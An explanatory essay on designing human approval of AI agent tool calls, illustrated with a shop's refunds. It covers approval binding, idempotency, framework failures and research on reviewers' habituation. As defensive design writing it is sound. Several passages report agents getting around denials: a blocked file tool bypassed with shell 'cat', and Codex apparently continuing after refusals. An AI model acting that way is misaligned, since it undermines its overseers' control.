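Suppose the shop's order numbers consist of "A-" and four digits, and its refunds never exceed 1,800.00. That allows 10,000 order numbers and 180,000 amounts, or 1.8 billion combinations. A computer that tries ten million hashes a second can test all of them in three minutes, and the one that matches reveals both values.

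The host can prevent this by adding a long random value to the arguments before hashing them and storing that value separately under stricter access controls. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes (HMACs), because nobody can check guesses against them without the secret key. With the same key, the same order number always produces the same hash, so an auditor can find repeated refunds, but anyone else who reads the log can also see which entries belong together.

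If an auditor has to read the original values, the shop needs *encryption*, which can be reversed with a key. The Flight Recorder stores the encrypted contents outside the chain and only their hash inside it. Each entry has its own key, so the shop can decrypt three entries for an auditor and keep the other 997 encrypted.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the chain itself then contains no sensitive content. That seems too strong for content as predictable as a refund, because someone could guess it and check the guess against an ordinary hash unless the hashed content includes a random value. A Merkle proof carries the same risk because it includes the hash of a neighboring entry.

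Because the contents are kept outside the chain, the shop can also delete a customer's complaint, or destroy the key to it, and the chain still passes every check. In the Flight Recorder, destroying the entry's own key isn't enough, because anyone who still has the batch key it is derived from, or the master key behind that, could recreate it. A separate random key for each entry would make deletion simpler, but the shop would have more keys to look after. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European privacy law.

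The law may require the shop to keep logs for a minimum period, but the shop doesn't have to keep every record for the same length of time. It could delete complaints once the time for disputes has passed and keep amounts and approvals for its accounts. Access can also differ by type of record, since an accountant may need the complaints for only a few cases. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export from the audit trail as a separate event, so the shop can also see who has read its customers' data.

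## How is an approval made to govern the action?

For an approval to govern a refund, the program that pays it has to check the approval itself and refuse any call that doesn't match. An audit trail can show that an employee approved a refund of 180.00 and that the shop then paid 1,800.00, but it can't stop the payment. This check works only if the software has already determined which calls need approval, fixed the exact call to be approved, shown it to the employee and stored her decision.

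### Rules that deny, allow or ask

Most tool calls don't need a person. The shop's host can first apply a list of rules to each call:

```text
deny              refund_order   total refunds would exceed the payment
deny              refund_order   the customer's bank has disputed the payment
ask a supervisor  refund_order   amount above 500.00
ask an employee   refund_order   amount up to 500.00
allow             get_order
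deny              any tool not listed
```

If the host stops at the first rule that matches, the order of the list matters. If someone later put "allow refunds below 50.00" at the top, the host would pay a refund of 30.00 even if the bank had disputed the payment. It is safer to apply every rule and use the most restrictive result, so that "deny" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". The new rule would then have no effect until someone also changed the employee rule to start at 50.00. That is inconvenient, but the shop can't remove an approval by accident.

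*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) combines results in this way and also requires the model to state what a call is for and what it will change. A server compares this statement with its own facts. The call is refused if the two contradict each other and reviewed if information is missing. Nothing the model writes can give it more authority than the rules already allow. The software returned the specified result in all 136 test scenarios, but Zhu and Wang wrote them themselves.

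Approval rules work best when they depend on values that determine the action's effect. An example in OpenAI's documentation requires approval for an email if its subject contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject, so an email headed "Your money is on its way" would go out without approval. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* has a better example, in which a `reimburse` tool needs confirmation for amounts above 1,000. The model can't get around that rule with different wording, because the amount it requests is the amount the tool pays.

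### Freezing the proposed call

If the rules require approval, the host should first complete the call, including any values that the shop's own code supplies, and then store it in a form that nobody changes afterwards. For the refund, the frozen proposal might look like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "c_7Qm2",
  "tool": "refund_order",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1041", "amount": "180.00" },
  "user": "customer_3307",
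  "expires": "2026-10-05T14:12:00Z"
}
```

The host computes a digest of the whole proposal, then builds the approval dialog from the same stored values. If the model wrote the dialog's text, the employee might read "partial refund for one cup" when the proposed refund was 180.00. The dialog should also show relevant facts from the shop's records, such as what the customer paid, and the host should keep a copy of what it displayed. These measures don't ensure that the employee reads the dialog carefully.

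When she clicks "Allow", the host stores her decision with the digest:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "ap_6104",
  "proposal_digest": "sha256:5d0e...",
  "decision": "allow",
  "approver": "employee_12",
  "decided_at": "2026-10-05T14:02:46Z"
}
```

This link between the decision and the exact action is the *approval binding*. The host can send the approval's identifier to the refund server in a custom `_meta` field, and the server looks up the record and the frozen proposal. It then rebuilds the proposal, taking the tool and arguments from the call it is about to run and the user from the shop's record of who placed the order, and computes the digest again. These digests are invented and shortened:

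| Call the server is about to run | Recomputed digest | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| 180.00 on order A-1041 at 14:02:48 | `5d0e` | Continues to the next check |
| 1,800.00 on order A-1041 at 14:02:48 | `a713` | Refuses, because the digest differs |
| 180.00 on another customer's order | `19cc` | Refuses, because the digest differs |
| 180.00 on order A-1041 at 14:20:00 | `5d0e` | Refuses, because the approval has expired |

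In the last row the digest still matches, so the server also has to compare the expiry time with its clock. Because the digest includes the expiry time, nobody can extend that time unnoticed after the employee has decided. The digest also includes the call identifier. Otherwise, two refunds of 30.00 on the same order, proposed in the same second, could share a digest, and one approval would match both.

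A digest contains no secret, so any program that can write to the approval records can forge an approval. The shop can restrict write access to one small program that the agent doesn't control. If the approval passes through software that the server doesn't trust, it needs a signature or a keyed code, as `requestState` does in MCP. *Approval Workflows*, the documentation for the small library ai-tool-guard, describes a signed, time-limited token for each pending call.

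The same library lets an approver change the arguments. This is useful when only one cup out of six was broken, but a refund of 30.00 isn't the call that the host froze, so the host should create a new proposal with a new digest and record that the approver changed the amount. The host can also limit the changes. In another of Google's examples, a manager approves a request for days off, and the code uses the smaller of the days requested and the days approved, so a typing error can't grant more days than the employee requested.

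### Does the approval still apply?

A matching digest shows that the call hasn't changed, but the circumstances may have. For example, the refund of 900.00 has been waiting for a supervisor since 22:40, and another employee refunds the same order by hand before she approves it in the morning. The tool, the arguments and the user all match the approval, but the call would refund the order a second time.

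Chang, Geng and Chang (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, make the general point that an action can be correct in form but out of date or in conflict with another. They treat every action that a model generates as an untrusted proposal until ordinary software has checked it against declared conditions. For the refund, the server should check just before it pays that:

- the customer's payment still stands, and total refunds won't exceed it
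- no "deny" rule now applies to the call
- the supervisor still has the authority to approve this amount
- the tool's definition hasn't changed since the host froze the proposal.

If one of these checks fails, the server should refuse, and the host can ask for a new decision based on the new facts. The server shouldn't quietly adjust the amount, because the supervisor approved 900.00 and may have had a reason for choosing it.

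The checks can also fail if two copies of the server check the order at the same moment. Both may find that nobody has refunded it, and both may then pay. The server can prevent this by reserving the refund in its database in the same step as the check, so that the second copy finds the reservation and stops.

### One approval, one payment

Even when only one copy of the server acts, it can pay a 30.00 refund twice if it loses the payment service's reply and retries.

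An *idempotency key* makes the second attempt harmless. The server sends a unique value with the request, and the payment service stores the result under that value. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again:

```text
14:02:48  key=ap_6104  30.00  paid as rf_88120, reply lost
14:03:02  key=ap_6104  30.00  returns rf_88120, no new payment
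```

Each approval should have its own key. If the server instead generates a new random key for each attempt, the payment service treats a retry as a new refund. If the server builds the key from the order number and the amount, the service blocks a legitimate second refund of 30.00 when the customer finds another broken cup. With one key per approval, the server can mark the approval as used, tie it to that key, and retry as often as needed. The protection lasts only as long as the payment service stores the key, so the server should look up the refund before a late retry.

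MCP doesn't provide this protection. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, released on 20 May 2026, notes that idempotency is "not directly enforced by MCP". It adds that MCP leaves idempotency to JSON-RPC and message queue specifications, and that builders may implement it badly or overlook it. JSON-RPC helps little, since its `id` only pairs a reply with a request.

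The NSA's guidance recommends that MCP messages carry an expiry time and protection against replays, and that builders cryptographically tie each request to its time and context. The guidance covers the November 2025 revision, but the July 2026 revision didn't close the gap. It still has only a label that lets a server claim that repeating a call is safe. The guidance also criticizes approvals that extend beyond what people agreed to, since an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without another approval.

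After the payment, the server should look up the refund with the payment service and check that the amount and order match the approval. If they don't, it's too late to refuse the refund, but the server can alert someone within a minute. The look-up also catches cases where the server reports "refunded" although the payment service rejected the request.

### Can the agent pay without an approval?

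All these checks are useless if the agent can reach the payment service another way, for instance with a script that reads the payment key from a file. The program that checks the approval therefore has to be the only one with the key.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, build a whole design around this requirement. (Bindschaedler also co-wrote the Flight Recorder proposal for audit logs.) In their main example, a coding agent wants to merge its changes into a company's protected code, but the same design would suit refunds. The agent can only propose an action. A separate program, the *commit adapter*, holds the credential and looks for an approval in a ledger to which software can add entries but not change them. It acts only if four conditions hold:

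1. The path that the agent actually took through the workflow included the right approval step. An approval on another branch doesn't count.
2. The decision belongs to the same version of the rules, and the same state of the ledger, that the software fixed when the transaction began.
3. The action matches the digest in the approval. If the approver edited the action, the record holds digests of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter runs only the result.
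4. If the software reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule instead of asking, the policy permitted this, the required checks passed, and any reuse has its own new record.

If the outside service fails after the approval is in the ledger, the adapter retries with an idempotency key derived from the approval record.

The second condition makes decisions easy to reconstruct, but it also means that if the shop lowers its refund limit at midnight, the refund that has been waiting since 22:40 still goes through under the old rules. Zhu and Wang instead want the software to reload the current rules and facts before it acts on an approved draft, though they haven't tested that step. Their approach seems safer for refunds, because the shop can record the old version of the rules without applying it. None of the four conditions requires checking the state of the order either, so the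 shop would have to add that check for an overnight refund.

The design also assumes one decision-maker for each approval, and it doesn't keep the credential away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's own credentials are accessible. A builder can give the adapter short-lived credentials that work for a single action, block the agent's network access to the payment service, or run the agent in a sandbox without the key.

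In one part of the evaluation, the program that checks workflows for missing approval steps made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflows. Other tests used 271,035 records of human decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The approved text or code was included in 252,386 of these records, and the software reproduced its digest exactly in every case. None of the tests involved a live system. The results show that the records are feasible, but not that an agent couldn't bypass the adapter.

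The table uses the same records to show how often the software could skip a review by reusing a matching earlier decision, and how often the result then differed from what the person had decided. The second percentage is a share of all cases, not only the skipped ones.

| Type of decision | Reviews skipped | Different from the person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% |
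| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

For writing suggestions, this means about 38 percent of the reused decisions differed from the person's. That isn't very surprising, since the match covered the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion itself. A shop would make the same mistake if it reused refund approvals whenever the complaint looked the same, without comparing the amounts.

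Automatic rules can be worse. A rule that skipped review of supposedly low-risk translations raised the share of skipped reviews to 25.0 percent and doubled the disagreement to 10.6 percent. In roughly 63 percent of the extra cases it skipped, the outcome differed from the person's. The ledger at least made it possible to identify the rule as the cause.

### How frameworks pause and resume

Few builders write all of this from scratch. Agent frameworks can pause a run before a sensitive call, save it, and resume it after the decision. OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangChain's LangGraph, and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) do this in different ways.

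| Question | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangGraph | Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it save? | The run's state, including approvals, tool inputs and the application's own data | The state of the workflow at a checkpoint | With its Resume feature, the results of tools that have finished |
| Where does it continue? | From the saved state | At the start of the step that paused | At the tool that hadn't finished |
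| How long does it wait? | The guide sets no limit | Indefinitely | The guide sets no limit |
| How does it match several answers? | By call; some can stay open while others continue | By the identifier of each pause, or by order within one step | By the identifier of each confirmation request |

In the Agents SDK, a call that needs approval pauses the run and appears in a list called `interruptions`. The application can save the run as text in a database and reload it when the supervisor arrives. Each approval normally covers one call, but a developer can pass `always_approve=True` to approve every later call to the same tool for the rest of the run, even after the run has been saved and reloaded. An employee who approved a refund of 180.00 this way would also have approved the next one, for 1,800.00. The saved text can contain secrets if the application keeps them in its data, so OpenAI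 advises developers to leave them out unless they intend to save them with the run.

When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it runs the whole step again from the beginning, not from the line of code where it paused. If the step emails the customer or makes a payment before it asks the supervisor, that action happens twice. LangChain therefore recommends placing such actions after the pause. It also advises developers to recheck prices, stock and policies after a long wait. Because a step can fail just after it has acted, LangChain further advises them to guard against duplicates in the outside system.

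LangGraph applications can also mix up answers when several pauses are pending. If two refunds pause in separate parallel steps, the application should return each answer with the identifier of its pause. If one step asks about both refunds, LangGraph matches the answers to the questions by order. Code that asks in a different order when the step reruns could apply the answer for one refund to the other.

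The confirmation feature in Google's ADK is still experimental. A reply must include the ID of the confirmation request. When the Resume feature is used, the reply must also include the ID of the original run, or ADK starts a new one. Google warns that a resumed workflow runs each tool at least once and possibly more, so developers must add their own duplicate check to tools that make purchases. In one code example, the tool reports that a manager has approved a large reimbursement whenever the confirmation is positive, without checking who confirmed it.

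None of the three guides describes a default time limit for a decision, so the builder has to choose one and decide what happens when it runs out. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that the software refuse the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. This is a good rule for refunds too. Cloudflare, which also offers agent-building tools, advises developers to set timeouts so that workflows don't wait forever. An expiry time in the frozen proposal is a second safeguard, because the server will refuse the action even if the paused run stays open by mistake and somebody approves it a week later.

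Long waits can also cause problems when the software is updated. If the shop installs a new version of its agent at midnight, the run saved at 22:40 may not work with the new code. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the saved run so that the matching code can load it. Google doesn't support changing a stopped workflow before resuming it.

### When the decision doesn't reach the action

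A framework can save the employee's decision correctly and still not act on it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, a study from November, tested for failures in both directions. They define two obligations:

- *Refusal safety*: after a refusal, the refused effect never happens, even if the software later reverses it.
- *Bounded authorization completeness*: every approved action finishes within a set number of steps, as long as it is still possible, still approved and its conditions still hold.

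An agent that does nothing satisfies refusal safety perfectly, yet most discussions of approval cover only that measure. Deng and colleagues confirmed this result with a program that refused all 100 of their test actions. A program that carried out everything completed all 100 approved actions, but also all 100 refused ones. Refusal safety and the completion of approved actions must therefore be measured together to show whether the decision makes a difference.

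To apply them, the software has to keep a list of unfinished work. At any moment, the pending actions are those in the latest decision that the agent hasn't completed:

P = A<sub>latest</sub> \ done

Here A<sub>latest</sub> is the set of actions the person most recently approved, "done" is the set of actions that have verifiably taken effect, and the backslash means "without". If a customer asks for two refunds and the employee approves both, P contains two actions at first and should be empty at the end.

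Deng and colleagues looked for failures in the model, the *harness* and the workflow. The model has to request the approved call, the harness is the software that runs the agent and resumes it after a pause, and the workflow has to send approvals and refusals down different paths. The researchers judged success by the state of the business data, such as whether an order was cancelled, and not by the agent's final message or another model's evaluation.

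#### The model

The first test used simulated tools for an online shop. For each of 100 situations, the researchers ran the agent once with an approval and once with a refusal, starting from the same data. They tested three models:

| Model | Approved cases completed | Refused effects that happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
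| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In total, the models completed 293 of 300 approved cases and carried out none of the refused actions. Each model was tested on 100 refusals, so its true rate of carrying out refused actions could still be up to about 3.7 percent.

Not all seven incomplete cases were clear mistakes. In one, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the person had already approved. In another, it confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on the order. But in a third, it found a price difference that the person hadn't seen and asked for confirmation, which is arguably what a careful agent should do. Deng and colleagues counted that case as unfinished but separated it from the clear omissions.

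Deng and colleagues then ran 3,300 more approved episodes with five versions of the prompt, and 68 remained incomplete. One version gave the model a running list of what the person had approved and what was already done, and the three models completed all 450 episodes with it. This looks promising, but the comparison covered only 30 tasks and the differences between prompts weren't statistically significant. They call these comparisons exploratory.

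#### The harness

The largest losses came from the software around the model. To isolate them, the researchers held the model's calls and the person's decisions fixed and changed only how the framework paused and resumed.

CrewAI omitted 336 of 672 approved effects, though it blocked all 672 refused ones. The omissions occurred when the framework paused in a part of the workflow where parallel branches meet or where it chooses the next branch. It saved the approval and the business data, but after resuming it no longer treated the approved step as pending. Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of CrewAI's code so that it restored its record of unfinished branches, and this copy completed all 672 approved effects.

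Google's ADK lost one of two approvals when the application sent both answers in one reply, in all three tasks and with each of the three models. ADK recorded two requests and two approvals but cancelled only one order. It carried out both cancellations when the application sent the answers separately, so a builder can avoid the fault that way until Google fixes it. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph completed every valid case in a smaller set of comparison runs.

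Agno failed in a different way. It pauses a call until someone confirms it, as Agno's *User Confirmation* explains, but in simulated banking tasks it didn't account for changes during the pause. In one set of tests, the person approved a transfer provided a minimum balance remained in the account. Another authorized payment went through first, so the transfer would break that condition, but Agno made it anyway in all four approved cases with each model. In a second set, the person sent a text message withdrawing approval for one transfer and approving another. The old transfer ran before the agent processed the message, again in all four cases per model.

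Deng and colleagues don't report a repair for Agno. The recheck described above would have blocked the transfers that broke the minimum balance. To stop the withdrawn transfers, the application would have to cancel the stored approval, because a chat message doesn't change it.

#### The workflow

The last test covered public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting apps and AI models by drawing a diagram. From 5,606 workflows, Deng and colleagues selected 100 with approval steps they could interpret. For 59 of these, they could compare an approval and a refusal of the same action.

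Four of the 59 workflows acted after a refusal. Three of them never checked the person's answer. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its path for refusals, but that path set the item's status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed the error.

All four passed a check for an approval step in the workflow. The step was visible in the diagram, and the person who clicked "Reject" would have had no reason to doubt that the rejection had worked.

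#### How far the results go

Deng and colleagues warn that their numbers don't estimate how common these failures are in real use. They chose situations likely to cause trouble and repeated the same ones many times. The 672 approved CrewAI cases come from only 42 original proposals, so "half of all approvals" describes the test, not CrewAI's users. The four n8n workflows make up 6.8 percent of the sample, but the researchers picked that sample for clear approval paths. The results also apply only to particular versions of each framework. The results do show that the failures can happen without an attacker. Deng and colleagues cite other work from 2026 on attacks against approval steps.

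The shop can copy this method with little work. Its developers can run each kind of refund twice on the same test order, once with an approval and once with a refusal, and then check the payment service's test account instead of the agent's message. The obvious cases to add are those that failed in the study: two approvals in the same reply, a restart while a refund is waiting, and an order that another employee refunds before the supervisor decides.

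## Do people review what they are asked to approve?

An approval can match a refund of 180.00 exactly and still offer no protection if the employee clicks "Allow" without reading the amount. Most of the evidence on how people handle such requests comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands, change files or contact other services. Many programmers say they often approve without looking closely. In a test with planted dangerous commands, most testers let the command through.

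### What programmers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers in August and September how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 203, 130 (64 percent) answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for any single type ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, the type closest to an MCP tool call.

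Developers who carefully read the code an agent writes don't necessarily read its permission requests. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. That difference could easily be chance (p = .383), but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. The odds for careful reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.42 times the odds for the others.

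Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A single survey can't show which came first, but it gives a shop little reason to expect a warning about bad refunds to make its employees read more carefully.

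The answers are self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be reasonable. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people finished suspiciously fast, and may have removed some honest answers or kept some false ones.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, heard a somewhat more reassuring account in October. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Many also said they saved their attention for requests that looked risky, with 77 percent taking more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent over unexpected ones.

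That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if a dangerous request looks dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside the script.

Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Six reports therefore involved both. These numbers don't show how often approval fails, because the researchers collected only reports of harm, demonstrated attacks and known flaws, not cases where a prompt worked.

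### What does a 97 percent approval rate show?

Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent. Anthropic suggests that review has become habitual, but also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

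The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. If the shop's agent proposes 200 calls in a day and six are wrong, an employee who refuses only those six approves 97 percent. An employee who refuses six calls at random has the same rate but will usually approve all six wrong ones. The shop can tell the two apart only if it knows which calls were wrong.

A blog post on Hyrax compares the 97 percent with another Anthropic figure, the 39 percent of Claude Code's plans that users reject before it starts work. The post concludes that people read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so even someone who read everything with equal care would probably reject plans more often than prompts.

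### Habit, trust or better code?

If the same people approve more over time, their attention may be fading. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this trend in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by coding agents. They studied code review, in which a person reads a finished change before it enters a project. A code reviewer has much more to look at, and usually more time, than someone facing a permission prompt.

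The table compares the first tenth of reviews, ordered by the reviewers' experience, with the last tenth.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, but by only 6.7 points, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, when Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28 percent became less so.

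Yu and colleagues favor habituation, meaning that people pay less attention to something they see repeatedly. Their main reason is that approvals rose while comments fell by 22 percent, and the two changes tended to occur in the same reviewers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because reviewers comment largely when they find problems, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read as closely as before.

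The agents received updates during the study, which covered about seven months of 2025, and Yu and colleagues have no measure of the code's quality. They do have some evidence against better agents as the explanation. Approval was more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date, whereas better agents should affect experienced and new reviewers at the same time. But a person's review count rises over time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which isn't much data for separating the two effects.

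Comparing agents' code with people's also doesn't show whether reviewers read what they approve. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of agents' changes and 37.8 percent of people's. By June, their approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' changes than for people's. Reviewers therefore hadn't become lenient toward everyone, but they could have stopped reading agents' code, learned to trust it for good reason, or been given better code to review.

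### A planted danger

A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by planting a known danger and counting how many people catch it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a dangerous command appeared in what looked like a routine prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it, according to Hyrax. The block rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

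The drop from 17 to 5 percent is better evidence of habituation than the code reviews are, since better code can't explain why people miss a dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this effect approval fatigue. But fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on, before they had much reason to be tired. The command may have been well disguised, or the testers may have had little to lose. An employee who is responsible for the shop's money might do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

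The shop could measure its own employees by planting one wrong refund a week on a dummy order and counting how many they refuse.

Some users stop answering prompts. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40 percent, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting they had never liked.

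Watching works for code because a programmer can usually undo an edit she notices a minute later, but it works badly for refunds because the payment service may have completed one before the employee notices it.

### What does "deny" refuse?

A careful refusal can also fail if the agent looks for another route. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals.

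An agent that tries another approach after a denial may have done nothing wrong, since users often want it to find a permitted way to finish. Salerno and colleagues give the example of a user who denies access to a password file. The user may object only to the agent reading the file, which leaves it free to try something else, or may want it to do nothing that requires the password. A single "Deny" button doesn't distinguish between the two, so the agent has to guess.

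The shop would have this problem if an employee refused a refund of 180.00 and the agent then issued store credit for 180.00 with another tool. A credit of 30.00 for the broken cup might be fine if she objected only to the amount, but any credit would be wrong if she refused because the customer had already received a replacement. The dialog could offer two choices, "Refuse this refund" and "No compensation for this order". For the second, the host should create a rule that denies every tool that compensates the customer, because a model can fail to follow an instruction not to use them.

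Zhong and colleagues found in 77 of their 290 reports that the agent could get around the software's rules on its built-in tools by using the shell. For instance, if a rule blocked the file-reading tool, the agent could still read the file with `cat`. The researchers therefore attach each rule to the file itself, so that it applies whichever command the agent uses.

### Fewer prompts

Asking people to approve actions was standard practice in April 2026. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules. Wang and colleagues conclude that no approach gives strong protection with little work for the user. They based this comparison on their own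 judgment and did not measure users' effort.

Sorting calls by risk is the obvious way to reduce the work.

For example, an employee who receives 200 approval prompts a day and spends 15 seconds on each needs 50 minutes. If software sends her only the riskiest 10 percent, she can review those 20 prompts in 5 minutes, or in 20 minutes if she spends a full minute on each. But this works only if the software identifies the risky calls correctly. If four of the 200 calls would do harm and the software sends her only three of them, the fourth runs without anyone seeing it, however carefully she reads.

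The software can sort actions by fixed rules, such as the amount of a refund, and MCP's tool annotations can help if the server is trustworthy. Wang and colleagues cite a research system, RTBAS, that requests approval only for risky actions. In controlled experiments, it prevented all the targeted attacks and made the agent only 2 percent less useful. None of the 21 products had adopted this approach.

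Software can also learn from past decisions. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. But where users approve 97 percent of prompts, a program that always predicted "allow" would be right 97 percent of the time. And if users approved some of those calls without reading them, the software would learn to repeat their mistakes. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks on "Allow" as a preference.

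Having users write the rules in advance may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules participants wrote blocked fewer excessive actions than reviewing each action individually or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they approved most of the excessive actions.

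### Better prompts, plans and undo

An approval prompt can show what an action will change instead of showing the raw command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected *diffs*, which list the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or cautious people may be more inclined to inspect them. Wu and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether previews improve decisions.

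Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small tasks in which a routine command, such as one that tidies code, also deleted or overwrote files. Ordinary Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. They then ran it on YoloFS, a file system that lists the changed files after every command and lets the agent undo the changes. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it judged the changes normal, but YoloFS held them back until the user's final review.

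On 112 routine tasks, the same system asked the user 0.4 questions per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, and completed about as many tasks. This is the best evidence here that software can both reduce prompts and limit damage. But a program played the user and always clicked "allow", so the tests don't show whether a tired person would have spotted the last three problems.

YoloFS can restore a deleted file, but it can't reverse a payment. The shop could instead hold each approved refund for ten minutes before sending it to the payment service, so that an employee or an alarm could cancel it. The customer would hardly notice the delay.

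Approving a plan or a batch replaces many small decisions with one larger one. There is little evidence on how people handle that larger decision, apart from the finding that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task instead of only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the rest. This preference doesn't show how many mistakes people catch.

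A plan also leaves details open. An employee who approves "refund the damaged items in these twelve complaints" hasn't seen the amounts. A batch should list all twelve refunds with their amounts, and the host should store a separate approval for each, so the server can still match each payment to what she saw.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox removes the need to ask for approval of actions whose effects stay inside it. Codex also averaged 0.4 approval prompts in the 112 routine tasks, because it ran commands in a sandbox and asked only when one had to run outside.

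The same design did poorly in the 11 tasks with hidden damage. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, and Codex then asked the user for permission to run them outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not the files it would destroy, so the user was again approving a command that looked harmless. Zhong and colleagues also attribute 41 of the 290 reports partly to sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed inside them. Repeated requests to run commands outside a sandbox can lead users to switch it off.

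In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is reasonable when the isolation works, but Anthropic's testers mistakenly believed theirs did.

### Automated reviewers

Wang and colleagues wrote in May that no deployed system let a model alone decide whether an action was safe. In August, however, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for most of its Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and developers who use the API.

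The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 percent, and did as well late in a session as early. If it and the testers made their mistakes independently, having a tester check everything the classifier allowed would raise the share blocked only to about 90.5 percent. A person adds much more if she knows something the classifier doesn't, for example that the customer phoned this morning to withdraw the complaint.

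Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic figures showing that auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and misses 17 percent of real "overeager" ones, in which the agent did more than the user wanted. At 200 calls a day, it would block a harmless call slightly less than once a day, which is tolerable. Missing one overeager action in six is harder to accept if the action is a large payment. The newsletter also quotes Anthropic's warning that auto mode can't simply replace a careful person on systems where mistakes could do serious harm.

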